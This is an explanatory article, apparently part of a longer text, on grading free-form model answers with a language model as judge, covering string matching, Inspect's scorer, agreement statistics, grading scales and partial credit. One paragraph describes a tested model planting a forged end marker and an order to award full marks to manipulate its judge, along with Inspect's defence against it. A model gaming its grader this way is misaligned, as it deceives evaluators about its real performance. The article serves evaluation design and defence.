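# Grading free-form answers with a language model as judge: graded scales, ties, partial credit and misleading verdicts

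## How does one language model grade another's answers?

Model grading, also known as LLM-as-a-judge, is the use of one large language model (LLM) to assess text that another has written. Evaluators use it mostly for free-form answers, which a model writes in its own words instead of picking a letter from a list of options. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but it cannot as easily tell whether a sentence is right. People can, but they are slow and expensive at the scale of modern testing. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested thirty-eight models on sixty graduate economics problems, with four versions of each problem and five runs per version, which produced more than 45,000 responses to mark.

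The judge is the model that grades the answers, usually a large instruction-tuned model. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with another question. Developers tune it by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it can carry out a request such as "compare this answer with that one and reply with a single letter". The judge needs no special training in grading, because the evaluator can write the grading scheme in ordinary English and change it from one test to the next.

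The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for evaluating chatbots. The researchers compared the judgments of strong models with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. The models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. But these judgments were about which reply people preferred, and a judge that predicts preferences well may still be poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

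### Why comparing strings fails

Take a question with a short, settled answer: in which city and year were the first modern Olympic Games held? The evaluator supplies a reference answer, "Athens, 1896". Six candidate answers come back:

- (A) "They opened in Athens in April 1896"
- (B) "Athens"
- (C) "Athens, in 1900"
- (D) "Paris, in 1900"
- (E) "I don't know"
- (F) "Greece, in the 1890s"

Anyone who knows the reference can see that A is right and that C and D are wrong. B leaves out the year, F is true but vague, and E is an abstention, a response that declines to answer.

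Comparing strings (sequences of characters) is the way to mark these that takes the least computation. Inspect, the evaluation software that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) publishes, includes several tools for this. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one that checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer and another that checks whether the whole answer equals the reference. Both mark an answer incorrect if it doesn't pass the check. None of the six candidates contains the string "Athens, 1896", so all six fail, including A.

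An evaluator can loosen the rule and search for "Athens" alone. Now A passes, but so do B and C, and C has the wrong year. Inspect also offers a word-overlap score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's distinct words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's distinct words that occur in the answer. A has six distinct words, two of which are in the reference, so the shares are 1/3 and 1 and its score is 0.50, which is lower than B's.

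| Candidate answer | Contains "Athens, 1896" | Contains "Athens" | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) They opened in Athens in April 1896 | no | yes | 0.50 |
| (B) Athens | no | yes | 0.67 |
| (C) Athens, in 1900 | no | yes | 0.40 |
| (D) Paris, in 1900 | no | no | 0 |
| (E) I don't know | no | no | 0 |
| (F) Greece, in the 1890s | no | no | 0 |

The table shows both kinds of grading mistake. Failing A is a strict error because it denies credit to a correct answer, and passing C is a lenient error because it credits a wrong one. Tightening a string rule reduces lenient errors but adds strict ones, and loosening it does the reverse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, gives the example of a reference that reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and answers that read "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". It reports that string rules err in both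 directions on such variants, whereas a judge reliably recognises that they mean the same thing. "Reliably" is fair for abbreviations and rewordings of this sort, but generous as a claim about judges in general.

### One grading run in Inspect

Inspect's standard tool for grading free-form answers is a scorer named `model_graded_qa()`. It is typical of the method, and its documentation is unusually explicit about the awkward cases.

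The run starts with the evaluator's dataset, which holds a question and a target for each item. Here the target is "Athens, 1896". Inspect calls the target the criterion when passing it to the judge, since it may contain guidance instead of an answer. One example in the documentation is "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France". UK AISI advises question writers to leave out of the guidance any context that the question did not ask for, because an automated grader may mark down a correct answer that lacks it. If the target were "Athens, 1896, opened by King George I", the judge might mark down answer A for not saying who opened the Games, even though the question didn't ask for this.

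A program then copies the question, the criterion, the candidate answer and the grading instructions into a template, which is a prompt with gaps. *R/scorer-model.R* (2025), a source file that translates an earlier version of the Inspect scorer into the programming language R, lists the task, the submission and the criterion, followed by the question "Does the submission meet the criterion?" The instructions then require the judge to explain its reasoning first and end with "GRADE" and a letter, C for a correct answer or I for an incorrect one.

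Current versions of Inspect also guard against answers that try to manipulate the judge. The model under test writes the candidate answer, so it could include a forged marker that appears to end the answer, followed by an order to award full marks. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect places each field between markers that carry a random eight-character code, generated afresh for every request, and the template includes an instruction for the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. The model under test cannot copy the code because it finishes writing before the code is generated.

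Inspect sends the completed prompt to the model the evaluator has named as grader. If the evaluator hasn't named one, the model under test grades its own answers. Inspect has an option to stop with an error instead, which is sensible to set. Akimitsu avoided self-grading by using two judges that were not among the tested models.

The judge writes its reasoning and then ends with a line such as "GRADE: C". The reasoning comes first because a language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Not all evaluators use this order. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific evidence, uses a prompt that limits the judge to a one-word reply. This costs less to run, but it leaves no visible reasoning for a person to inspect when a verdict looks odd. The judge may still have reasoned, since many recent models do so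 in a hidden channel before their visible reply.

Next, a short program searches the reply for the verdict. Its search rule, the grade pattern, takes the last "GRADE:" followed by a letter, because the judge's reasoning may quote a candidate answer that contains "GRADE: C". If an evaluator changes the instructions so that the judge ends with, for example, "Verdict: pass", the evaluator has to change the pattern too, or the program will find nothing.

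The last step is to convert each letter to a number. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives the default values as 1 for C, 0 for I, 0.5 for P (a partly correct answer) and 0 for N (no answer). Accuracy is the average of these values. In the running example, if the judge returns C for answer A and I for the other five, the accuracy is 1/6, or about 0.17. The default instructions don't give the judge N as an option, so "I don't know" gets an I, as does "Paris, in 1900".

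A judge can give a P only if the evaluator turns on partial credit, which is off by default. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference page, if a judge returns a P that the instructions did not offer, Inspect discards the verdict and leaves the answer without a score. With partial credit on, a judge that gave P to answers B and F would raise the average from 0.17 to 0.33, although the answers had not changed. Two accuracy figures from the same scorer are therefore comparable only if partial credit was on for both or off for both.

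An evaluator can also use several models as graders. Each grades the answer separately, and by default a grade stands only if more than half of them give it. *SciEGQA* uses five graders this way and counts an answer as correct when at least three pass it.

A judge may grade the same answer differently on a second run. Judges usually run on their provider's default settings, which often include a temperature of around 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is), so verdicts on borderline answers can change. Setting the temperature to zero, where the model allows it, reduces this variation. UK AISI cautions that some can remain even then, and recommends grading repeatedly and looking at how much the grades vary.

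### What the instructions decide

Inspect's default instructions list the letter grades but barely define a correct answer, leaving that to the criterion and the judge. Other evaluators define the standard explicitly, and small differences in wording determine the grade in real cases.

The *SciEGQA* prompt tells the judge to accept any answer that means the same as the reference. A response fails if it conflicts with the reference, leaves out something the question requires, adds a serious mistake or doesn't address the question. In the Olympic example, B (no year), C and D (contradictions) and E (no answer) fail fairly clearly. F is less clear-cut, but "Greece, in the 1890s" names no city or year, so a judge that follows the wording should reject it.

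The judge prompt in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), a work on training models to search for information, requires an answer to be consistent with the reference in meaning. It allows differences in wording or language, and it allows extra content that doesn't conflict with the correct answer. For questions about numbers, the values must be "equal or very close". This tolerance is reasonable for a measured distance or a population, but it could let wrong dates pass. The year 1900 is within a quarter of one percent of 1896, so a judge that took the rule literally could accept answer C. Most judges would probably still reject C, because the prompt also requires the core meaning to be correct, but they would have to infer that the tolerance shouldn't apply to years.

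### When no verdict can be extracted

Sometimes the program finds no usable grade in the judge's reply. The reply may be in the wrong format, cut off by a length limit or contain a letter that was not an option. Inspect does not query the judge again. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, it marks the answer "unscored" and leaves it out of the average. The page gives an example with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one that hits a technical error during scoring and one with an unreadable verdict. If the run continues after the error, the reported accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two answers count.

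Inspect is stricter with the tested model than with the judge. If a string-based scorer expects an answer in a set format and the tested model doesn't produce it, the answer counts as incorrect and stays in the average. The reasoning is that following the format is part of the tested model's task, whereas a judge's failure to give a usable grade is no evidence about the answer it was grading.

Leaving out unreadable verdicts is defensible, but a single accuracy figure hides the effect. Suppose a judge passes 60 answers out of 100, fails 30 and returns 10 unreadable verdicts. The reported accuracy is 60/90, or 67%, but if all ten verdicts had been readable, it could have been anything from 60% to 70%. The omission would do little harm on average if verdicts were lost at random, but they may not be. When Akimitsu asked the study's main judge to assess the explanations in 22,800 responses, it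 failed on two of them across several attempts, and these were 33,000 and 36,000 characters long. Two is a negligible number, but they suggest that long, rambling answers are likely to be the hard cases, and such answers are probably right less often than the rest. Akimitsu passed the responses the main judge couldn't grade to a second judge, which keeps them in the data but mixes two graders.

Inspect reports how many answers it scored and how many it did not, and both numbers are worth checking. They can still mislead when the evaluator asks the model each question several times. By default, Inspect averages the repeats before counting, so a question with one correct attempt and one unreadable verdict is recorded as fully scored, with a score of 1.0, and the totals omit the unreadable verdict.

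### Strings first, judge second

Calling a judge takes time and costs money, and many answers match the reference exactly, so a common compromise is to run a string comparison first and call the judge only when it finds no match. *Knowledge-Graph Paths* uses its judge prompt this way. Inspect supports this with `cascade()`, which runs scorers in order of cost and stops at the first one that returns "correct".

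The string match can accept an answer but can't finally reject one, since every miss goes on to the judge. On its own, string matching is useless because it rejects correct answers such as answer A, but here those errors do no damage because the judge checks the rejected answers again. If the string rule accepts a wrong answer, however, no later stage checks it. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* therefore concludes that the early stages must not be prone to false positives, and adds that exact match meets this condition and "a lenient heuristic does not".

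*ContinuityBench* (2026) tests whether a fact from a conversation survives when a service switches from one model provider to another. It passes any response that contains the expected fact word for word, ignoring capitals, and calls the judge only for the rest. The paper justifies this by saying that such matches are unambiguous, but a response can contain the expected fact and deny it. For example, "It was not Athens, 1896, but Paris, 1900" contains the reference answer "Athens, 1896". The risk is probably small for short replies to simple questions, and the rule does reduce the number of judge calls. A match is much weaker evidence in a long answer that weighs several possibilities before settling on one. Akimitsu is more careful, applying the rule only to short answers that match in "an exact and safe way", and reports that in checks the rule never passed a wrong answer.

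### One answer or two, with a reference or without

So far the judge has marked one answer at a time against a reference. In much of the work on model judges, the judge instead sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests several judges of this kind. The simplest asks the model to pick an answer without explanation, while a more elaborate one has the model write its own reference answer before analysing the two it was given. *JudgeBench* also tests reward models, which score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is taken as the preferred one.

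The better of two answers can still be wrong. Given "Athens, in 1900" and "Paris, in 1900", a good judge should choose the first, even though it is incorrect. Findings about judges that compare answers, including the 80% agreement reported in 2023, should therefore be applied with caution to judges that grade single answers.

The other distinction is whether the judge has a reference. In reference-free judging, it has to rely on its own knowledge. One prompt in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives the judge only a question and a candidate answer, with instructions to decide "using your own knowledge" whether the answer is correct. The judge has to give its decision before a brief explanation, so the explanation cannot inform the decision. A second mode adds web search results. Without them, a judge that wrongly placed the first Games in 1900 would fail answer A and pass answer C, with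 a fluent explanation for each verdict.

An evaluator can also leave out the reference by accident. If an Inspect dataset has no target for a question, the criterion field in the prompt is empty, and the judge must grade using only the question and the answer.

UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which sets out rules and recommendations for evaluations of AI agents, asks contributors to use model grading only to match the content of an answer against a known correct one. It discourages uses such as having a model rate outputs numerically, citing known problems with accuracy and bias. Matching is a much easier task for the judge, because a model can see that A agrees with "Athens, 1896" without knowing anything about the Olympics.

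### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Whether a judge reads well enough is an empirical question, and the usual first step is to have a second grader, human or machine, mark the same answers and see how often the two agree. The raw percentage flatters them. If two graders each pass nine answers out of ten without reading a word, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

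κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each grader passed answers at random at its own overall pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Akimitsu, for example, used Grok 4.3 as its main judge. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded a sample of 2,750 responses, and both judges returned a verdict on the final answer for 2,634 of them.

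| | Gemini: correct | Gemini: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: correct | 1,485 | 6 | 1,491 |
| Grok: incorrect | 56 | 1,087 | 1,143 |
| Total | 1,541 | 1,093 | 2,634 |

The judges agree on 1,485 + 1,087 = 2,572 of the 2,634 responses, so the observed agreement is p_o = 2,572/2,634 = 0.976. Grok passes 56.6% of the responses and Gemini 58.5%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a response with probability 0.566 × 0.585 = 0.331 and both would fail it with probability 0.434 × 0.415 = 0.180, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.511. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.95.

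That kappa is very high, partly because every problem has one verified answer and both judges received it along with a worked solution. The pass rate also contributed. If both judges had passed 95% of the responses, chance agreement would have been 0.905, and the same 97.6% raw agreement would have produced a kappa of only about 0.75. A kappa from one test therefore does not transfer to another with easier questions, even if the judges are just as careful.

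Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy. A mistake in the reference solutions would lead both judges to the same wrong verdict, so they would still agree. The 62 disagreements are more informative, because in 56 of them Grok failed a response that Gemini passed. Grok may have been too strict, Gemini too lenient, or both, and the only way to tell is to read the 56 responses. The choice of judge changes the tested models' measured accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. It hardly affects the study's main measurement, which is how much an irrelevant passage in a problem lowers accuracy. The estimated drop in this sample is 15.0 points under Grok and 15.2 under Gemini, presumably because Grok was about equally strict on problems with and without the passage.

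## What do the grades on a four-point scale mean?

If a question asks where and when the first modern Olympics were held, a judge that can only pass or fail answers may have to treat "Athens" and "Paris, in 1900" alike, although "Athens" is half right. For more detail, evaluators often give the judge four verdicts to choose from, but "four-point scale" can refer to two different designs. On an ordered scale, such as 0 to 3, each step up means a better answer. A mixed scale combines grades of quality with a label for a different kind of response, such as "missing" for an abstention. The difference matters when evaluators average the verdicts, because averaging treats every label as a point on a single scale from worst to best.

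### The Olympic answers on an ordered scale

Suppose the evaluator defines four grades for the question about the first modern Olympic Games:

- 3: gives everything the question asks for, without errors
- 2: correct as far as it goes, but leaves out something the question asks for
- 1: partly correct, with an error in something the question asks for
- 0: nothing correct

"They opened in Athens in April 1896" (A) gets a 3, "Athens" (B) a 2, "Athens, in 1900" (C) a 1 and "Paris, in 1900" (D) a 0. B and C both name the right city, but B ranks higher because a wrong year loses more points than a missing one. That choice makes sense if people will rely on the answer. A teacher who wants students to attempt every part of a question might rank C above B.

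"I don't know" (E) doesn't fit naturally on this scale. It contains nothing correct, so the wording implies a grade of 0, the same as D, even though D would mislead a reader who trusted it and E would not. Raising E to 1 would give it the same grade as C, which names the right city. Either way, the grade doesn't show that the model declined to answer.

"Greece, in the 1890s" (F) is a borderline case. It contains no error, which suggests a 2, but it names neither the city nor the year, which suggests a 0. Rewording the grades could settle this, for example by requiring at least one of the requested facts in full for a 2. It would not help with E, because an abstention is a different kind of answer from the others.

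### No middle grade

A scale with an even number of grades has no middle grade. The midpoint of 0 to 3 is 1.5, so a judge that is unsure about F and avoids both extremes still has to choose 1 or 2.

With an odd number of grades, the judge can choose the middle one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judge models, uses three grades for how well an answer matches the reference: 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. It then rescales them to 0, 0.5 and 1. B and C would probably both get a 2, so the scale would not distinguish an omission from an error. The method also grades every answer twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference the second time, and averages the results. A final score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the judge found a partial match both times, or an exact match once and no match the other time.

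Graders may use a midpoint to avoid deciding, which is one argument for dropping it. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model graders clustered their scores near the centre and avoided the extremes. A middle grade is also hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) draws on research with human respondents to argue that the middle category in an opinion questionnaire is ambiguous rather than neutral, and that it differs from an option not to answer. In grading, a middle score could likewise mean "half right" or "hard to tell".

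How an evaluator numbers the grades can matter too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten judge models rate the toxicity of sentences on several scales. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 1–7 scale, probably because the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. The error shrank when the prompt explained the scores in more detail.

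Removing the midpoint forces a decision but gives the judge no more information, so if the judge is unsure about F, its choice between 1 and 2 may depend on small details of the prompt. An evaluator may also remove the midpoint later, when reporting the results. *RECITE* (2026), which is about revising the eligibility criteria of clinical trials, has a judge grade proposed criteria from 0 to 4, where 2 means "partial correspondence with notable gaps". It then reports the share of grades at 3 or above, so the middle grade counts as failing.

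### What grade descriptions do

A grading prompt needs to define what each grade means. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed parts of a grading prompt and measured how well the scores still correlated with human scores. The judges graded answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer and grading criteria, which included a general principle and a description of each grade.

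| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Without the grading criteria | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Without either | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria harmed grading more than removing the reference did. But when Yamauchi and colleagues described only grades 1 and 5, the correlation was at least as high as when they described all five, and they question whether the intermediate descriptions are necessary.

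That may be good advice for ranking models, but it is less convincing when somebody needs to know what a particular grade means. If the Olympic scale described only 3 and 0, one judge might give "Athens" a 2 and "Athens, in 1900" a 1, and another might do the opposite. Both judges' scores could still correlate well with human scores over a whole test, where most answers are easier to grade. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, acknowledges similar findings but describes every grade anyway, to make clear what each score means. Writing the descriptions also showed that, for some criteria, even human experts could not apply five levels accurately, so those criteria were switched to two.

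### From labels to numbers

A mixed scale has a place for "I don't know", but the evaluator must still decide how many points that label is worth. Two benchmarks with very similar labels made opposite choices.

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 4,409 factual questions for systems that search for information before answering. Human graders gave each answer one of four labels. A "perfect" answer (1 point) is correct and contains nothing invented, and an "acceptable" one (0.5) is useful despite minor errors or omissions. "Missing" (0) covers refusals, empty responses and requests to clarify the question, and "incorrect" (−1) covers wrong and irrelevant answers. Yang and colleagues penalize incorrect answers because, they say, these damage users' trust more than missing ones do.

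The graders' instructions used different numbers, with 0 for missing, 1 for incorrect, 2 for acceptable and 3 for accurate (the "perfect" label). These numbers are only codes, although they look like an ordered scale. Averaging them would give a wrong answer more credit than "I don't know", when the benchmark is meant to give it less.

Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, give a wrong answer more credit than a refusal. Their system answers questions about companies' financial filings, and a judge labels each answer correct, partial, incorrect or failure, for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. "Failure" means that the answer is a refusal, irrelevant or empty. Technical faults in the grading have a separate label, "error".

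The two schemes would treat the Olympic answers roughly as follows:

| Candidate answer | Ordered scale | CRAG | FinSkillOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) They opened in Athens in April 1896 | 3 | perfect, 1 | correct, 5 |
| (B) Athens | 2 | probably acceptable, 0.5 | partial, 3 |
| (C) Athens, in 1900 | 1 | incorrect, −1 | incorrect, 1 |
| (D) Paris, in 1900 | 0 | incorrect, −1 | incorrect, 1 |
| (E) I don't know | no natural place | missing, 0 | failure, 0 |
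| (F) Greece, in the 1890s | between 0 and 2 | acceptable or incorrect | probably partial, 3 |

Both mixed scales have a label for E, but neither separates C from D. One of the four labels is for abstentions, which leaves only three for the quality of the other answers.

The points also determine when a system should guess. Assume that a system is right with probability p and that no answers are partly correct. Under CRAG's points, an attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half. Under the FinSkillOps points, an attempt scores 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average and a refusal scores 0, so guessing is always better, even for a system that is never right.

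CRAG's order seems better suited to financial questions too, because an analyst can look up a figure after a refusal but may not notice a wrong one. There is still a case for marking refusals harshly if the filings contain the answer, since the system then failed to find it. Irrelevant and empty responses also belong at the bottom of most scales.

The choice can change which system comes out ahead. Yang and colleagues published the human labels for five commercial systems of 2024, so it is possible to score the same labels with the FinSkillOps points, treating "acceptable" as "partial":

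| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Incorrect | Missing | CRAG score (%) | Score with 5/3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 50.6 | 3.66 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 49.3 | 3.51 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 41.5 | 3.64 |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 41.4 | 3.08 |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 8.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 34.9 | 3.31 |

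Copilot Pro ranks first in both columns, but ChatGPT Plus overtakes Gemini Advanced, and Perplexity.ai overtakes Meta SG. Meta SG has the fewest wrong answers and the most abstentions, so it does relatively well when a wrong answer loses a point and comes last when an abstention scores lowest. The comparison is approximate because "acceptable" allows minor errors, whereas "partial" does not allow contradictions. But the answers and their labels are the same in both columns, so only the points can have changed the order.

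CRAG's automatic grader merged "perfect" and "acceptable" into a single label, "accurate", worth a full point, and kept 0 for missing and −1 for incorrect answers. The score is the share of accurate answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Merging the human labels in the table the same way would raise every system's score by half its share of acceptable answers, or 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. The contest based on the benchmark used both scales. According to the rules Meta (2024) published on the contest's website, the automatic grader selected the ten best teams, and human graders using four labels then chose the top three for each task. An incomplete but useful answer could therefore earn a full point in the first stage and half a point in the second.

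Abstentions were the easiest responses to label. When Yang and colleagues compared their two judge models with human graders, both models identified every missing answer correctly. But the systems being graded were told to reply "I don't know" when unsure, and an answer that hedges at length before offering a guess might be harder to classify.

### How many grades should there be?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items on all three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered subjects including sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries.

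The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means the scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a judge that ranks the answers correctly but scores them all too high. If people give four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.77.

The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement was highest on the shortest scale, but it did not fall steadily as the range grew. The best scale was 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and 0–100 for sentence similarity, although 25 items per benchmark is too few to draw firm conclusions from such differences. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On 0–5, the ICC with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o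 and 0.596 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

This is only indirect evidence about four-point scales. None of the scales had four grades, and Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on all of them. A judge on the 0–5 scale could answer 3.5, for example, so the experiment compared numerical ranges and did not test how many separate grades a judge can use. Most of the items also had little to do with checking an answer against a reference.

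Results from other experiments vary. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that fine scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) did slightly better than scales with seven whole-number grades. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error per item was 0.44 points on the fine scales and 0.55 on the coarse ones. Some of this gain may come from rounding. The researchers compared each judge with the average of ten or fifteen people, and a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot match an average of 4.3.

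*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) chose three grades because of an earlier experiment, ELITR-Bench. In that experiment, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores distinguished only three levels of human-judged quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that five grades were modestly more reliable than three for qualities such as coherence, and that seven were not consistently better than five.

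*ResearchRubrics* (2025) argues for using only two labels. Its judges checked research reports against lists of criteria. Their agreement with people, measured by macro F1, which averages a judge's performance over the labels, was 0.72–0.76 with two labels and 0.53–0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But some of the drop is unavoidable, because an extra label creates new ways to disagree even if the judge reads just as carefully.

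The choice of four grades for correctness therefore remains largely untested. It is defensible, because four lies between three and five, and scales with those numbers of grades worked reasonably well elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that four is best.

### When a judge is one grade off

Judges often miss the exact grade but come close. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026), a judge graded answers to students' questions from 0 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's reference answers. An expert graded 100 of the answers on the same scale. Averaged over three runs, the judge matched the expert's grade in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using five grades matched human experts' combined verdict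 in 66.7% of 135 cases and came within one grade in 98.5%.

The programming figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Van Mullem and colleagues used the expert's grades to improve the judge's prompt and then measured agreement on the same 100 answers. "Within one point" is also a weak standard on a short scale. Two graders who choose at random will be within one point of each other 44% of the time with six grades and 63% of the time with four.

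If the evaluator only needs an average, one-grade errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the evaluator sets a cut-off, a one-grade error matters only when it moves an answer across the cut-off. In the programming study, an answer graded 3 or higher is acceptable to show to a student, so confusing a 2 with a 3 changes the outcome, but confusing a 4 with a 5 does not.

Suppose that 40 answers out of 100 deserve a 2 and another 40 deserve a 3, and that the judge gives a 3 to four of the first group and a 2 to four of the second. The pass rate doesn't change, but eight outcomes are wrong: four unacceptable answers pass (lenient errors) and four acceptable ones fail (strict errors). The same number of mistakes between 4 and 5 would produce no wrong outcomes, because both grades pass.

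The judge's instructions in that study are least clear at the boundary between 2 and 3. An answer can get a 3 if it lacks one core idea, but gets a 2 if it lacks two or more key points. The grade may therefore depend on whether the judge counts a sentence in the reference as one point or two. Under the prompt, a grade of 3 or higher also means that the core teaching points are covered, which conflicts with allowing a 3 when one is missing. An evaluator who plans to use a cut-off should take particular care when describing the grades on either side of it.

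A shorter scale does not avoid the problem. A 0–5 scale has five boundaries between neighbouring grades, and a four-point scale has three. If a judge's one-grade errors were spread evenly over the boundaries, a fifth of them would cross the cut-off on the longer scale and a third on the shorter one.

The agreement figure that matters is therefore how often graders agree on whether an answer passes. *FINSKILLOPS* reports that two team members labelled the same 150 answers and disagreed about 27 of them. In 11 cases they disagreed about whether the answer was correct, and in the other 16 about whether it was partial, incorrect or a failure. Those 16 don't affect the result if only correct answers pass. If partial answers pass too, any of the 16 in which one person chose "partial" would change the result.

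## How should partly correct answers be graded?

"Partly correct" covers several different faults, and two graders who see the same fault may still disagree about how much credit to take off. The question about the city and year of the first modern Olympics, with the reference answer "Athens, 1896", can illustrate six of them:

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | Athens |
| Too coarse | Greece, in the 1890s |
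| One element false | Athens, in 1900 |
| Correct, with a false addition | Athens in 1896, where Queen Victoria opened them |
| Several answers offered | Athens in 1896 or Paris in 1900 |
| Right conclusion, poor reasoning | Athens in 1896, because the ancient Games took place there |

Someone who asks for a city and a year can see that "Athens" is incomplete and "Greece, in the 1890s" is too vague, but they could easily miss the wrong year in "Athens, in 1900".

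A false addition is harder for the judge to catch. The reference doesn't mention King George I of Greece, who opened the 1896 Games, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training or ignore the claim that Queen Victoria opened them. The reference doesn't help with the false reason in the last row either (the ancient Games took place at Olympia). Reasoning hardly matters when the question asks for a city and a year, but in a law exam it may be most of what the examiner wants to test.

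### Four policies

An evaluator can require everything to be right, accept any correct part, give every partly correct answer half credit, or split the reference into points and grade each one. Here the points are the city and the year, worth half a mark each:

| Candidate answer | All or nothing | Any correct part | Fixed half credit | City and year separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
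| Greece, in the 1890s | 0 | probably 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Athens, in 1900 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Athens in 1896, where Queen Victoria opened them | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 |
| Athens in 1896 or Paris in 1900 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Athens in 1896, because the ancient Games took place there | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 |

Where the table gives two values, the policy's name alone doesn't determine the score. The instructions also have to specify whether false additions affect the score and how to grade an answer that lists alternatives.

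All-or-nothing grading makes sense when an incomplete answer is useless, as with a password or the dose of a drug. It also leaves the judge with the fewest decisions. Its drawback is that a nearly correct answer scores the same as a completely wrong one. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, written by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen for UK AISI, recommends defining partly correct answers because partial credit can show that models are getting close before they succeed.

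Accepting any answer that contains a correct part keeps the judge from grading long answers too strictly, but it rewards hedging. If the correct answer is a city, a model that can't identify it can list Athens, Paris, London and Rome and get full marks as long as one of them is right.

A fixed half credit, which CRAG gives to "acceptable" answers, distinguishes near misses from wrong answers with little extra work. But an average of 0.5 could mean that every answer was half right, or that half the answers were perfect and the rest earned no credit. Reporting the number of answers with each label avoids this ambiguity.

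Grading by points shows which part of an answer was missing. But as described above, it gives "Athens" and "Athens, in 1900" the same score, so a model that gets only the city right isn't penalized for adding a wrong year. If each false element subtracted half a mark, "Athens" would still score 0.5, but "Athens, in 1900" would drop to 0 and "Paris, in 1900" to −1. As with CRAG's points, guessing would then raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

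### Two opposite prompts

Published grading prompts range from accepting almost any partly correct answer to rejecting almost all of them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether five models made more mistakes after training to write in a warmer style. (*Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.) The judge, GPT-4o, accepts an answer if any part of it agrees with the reference.

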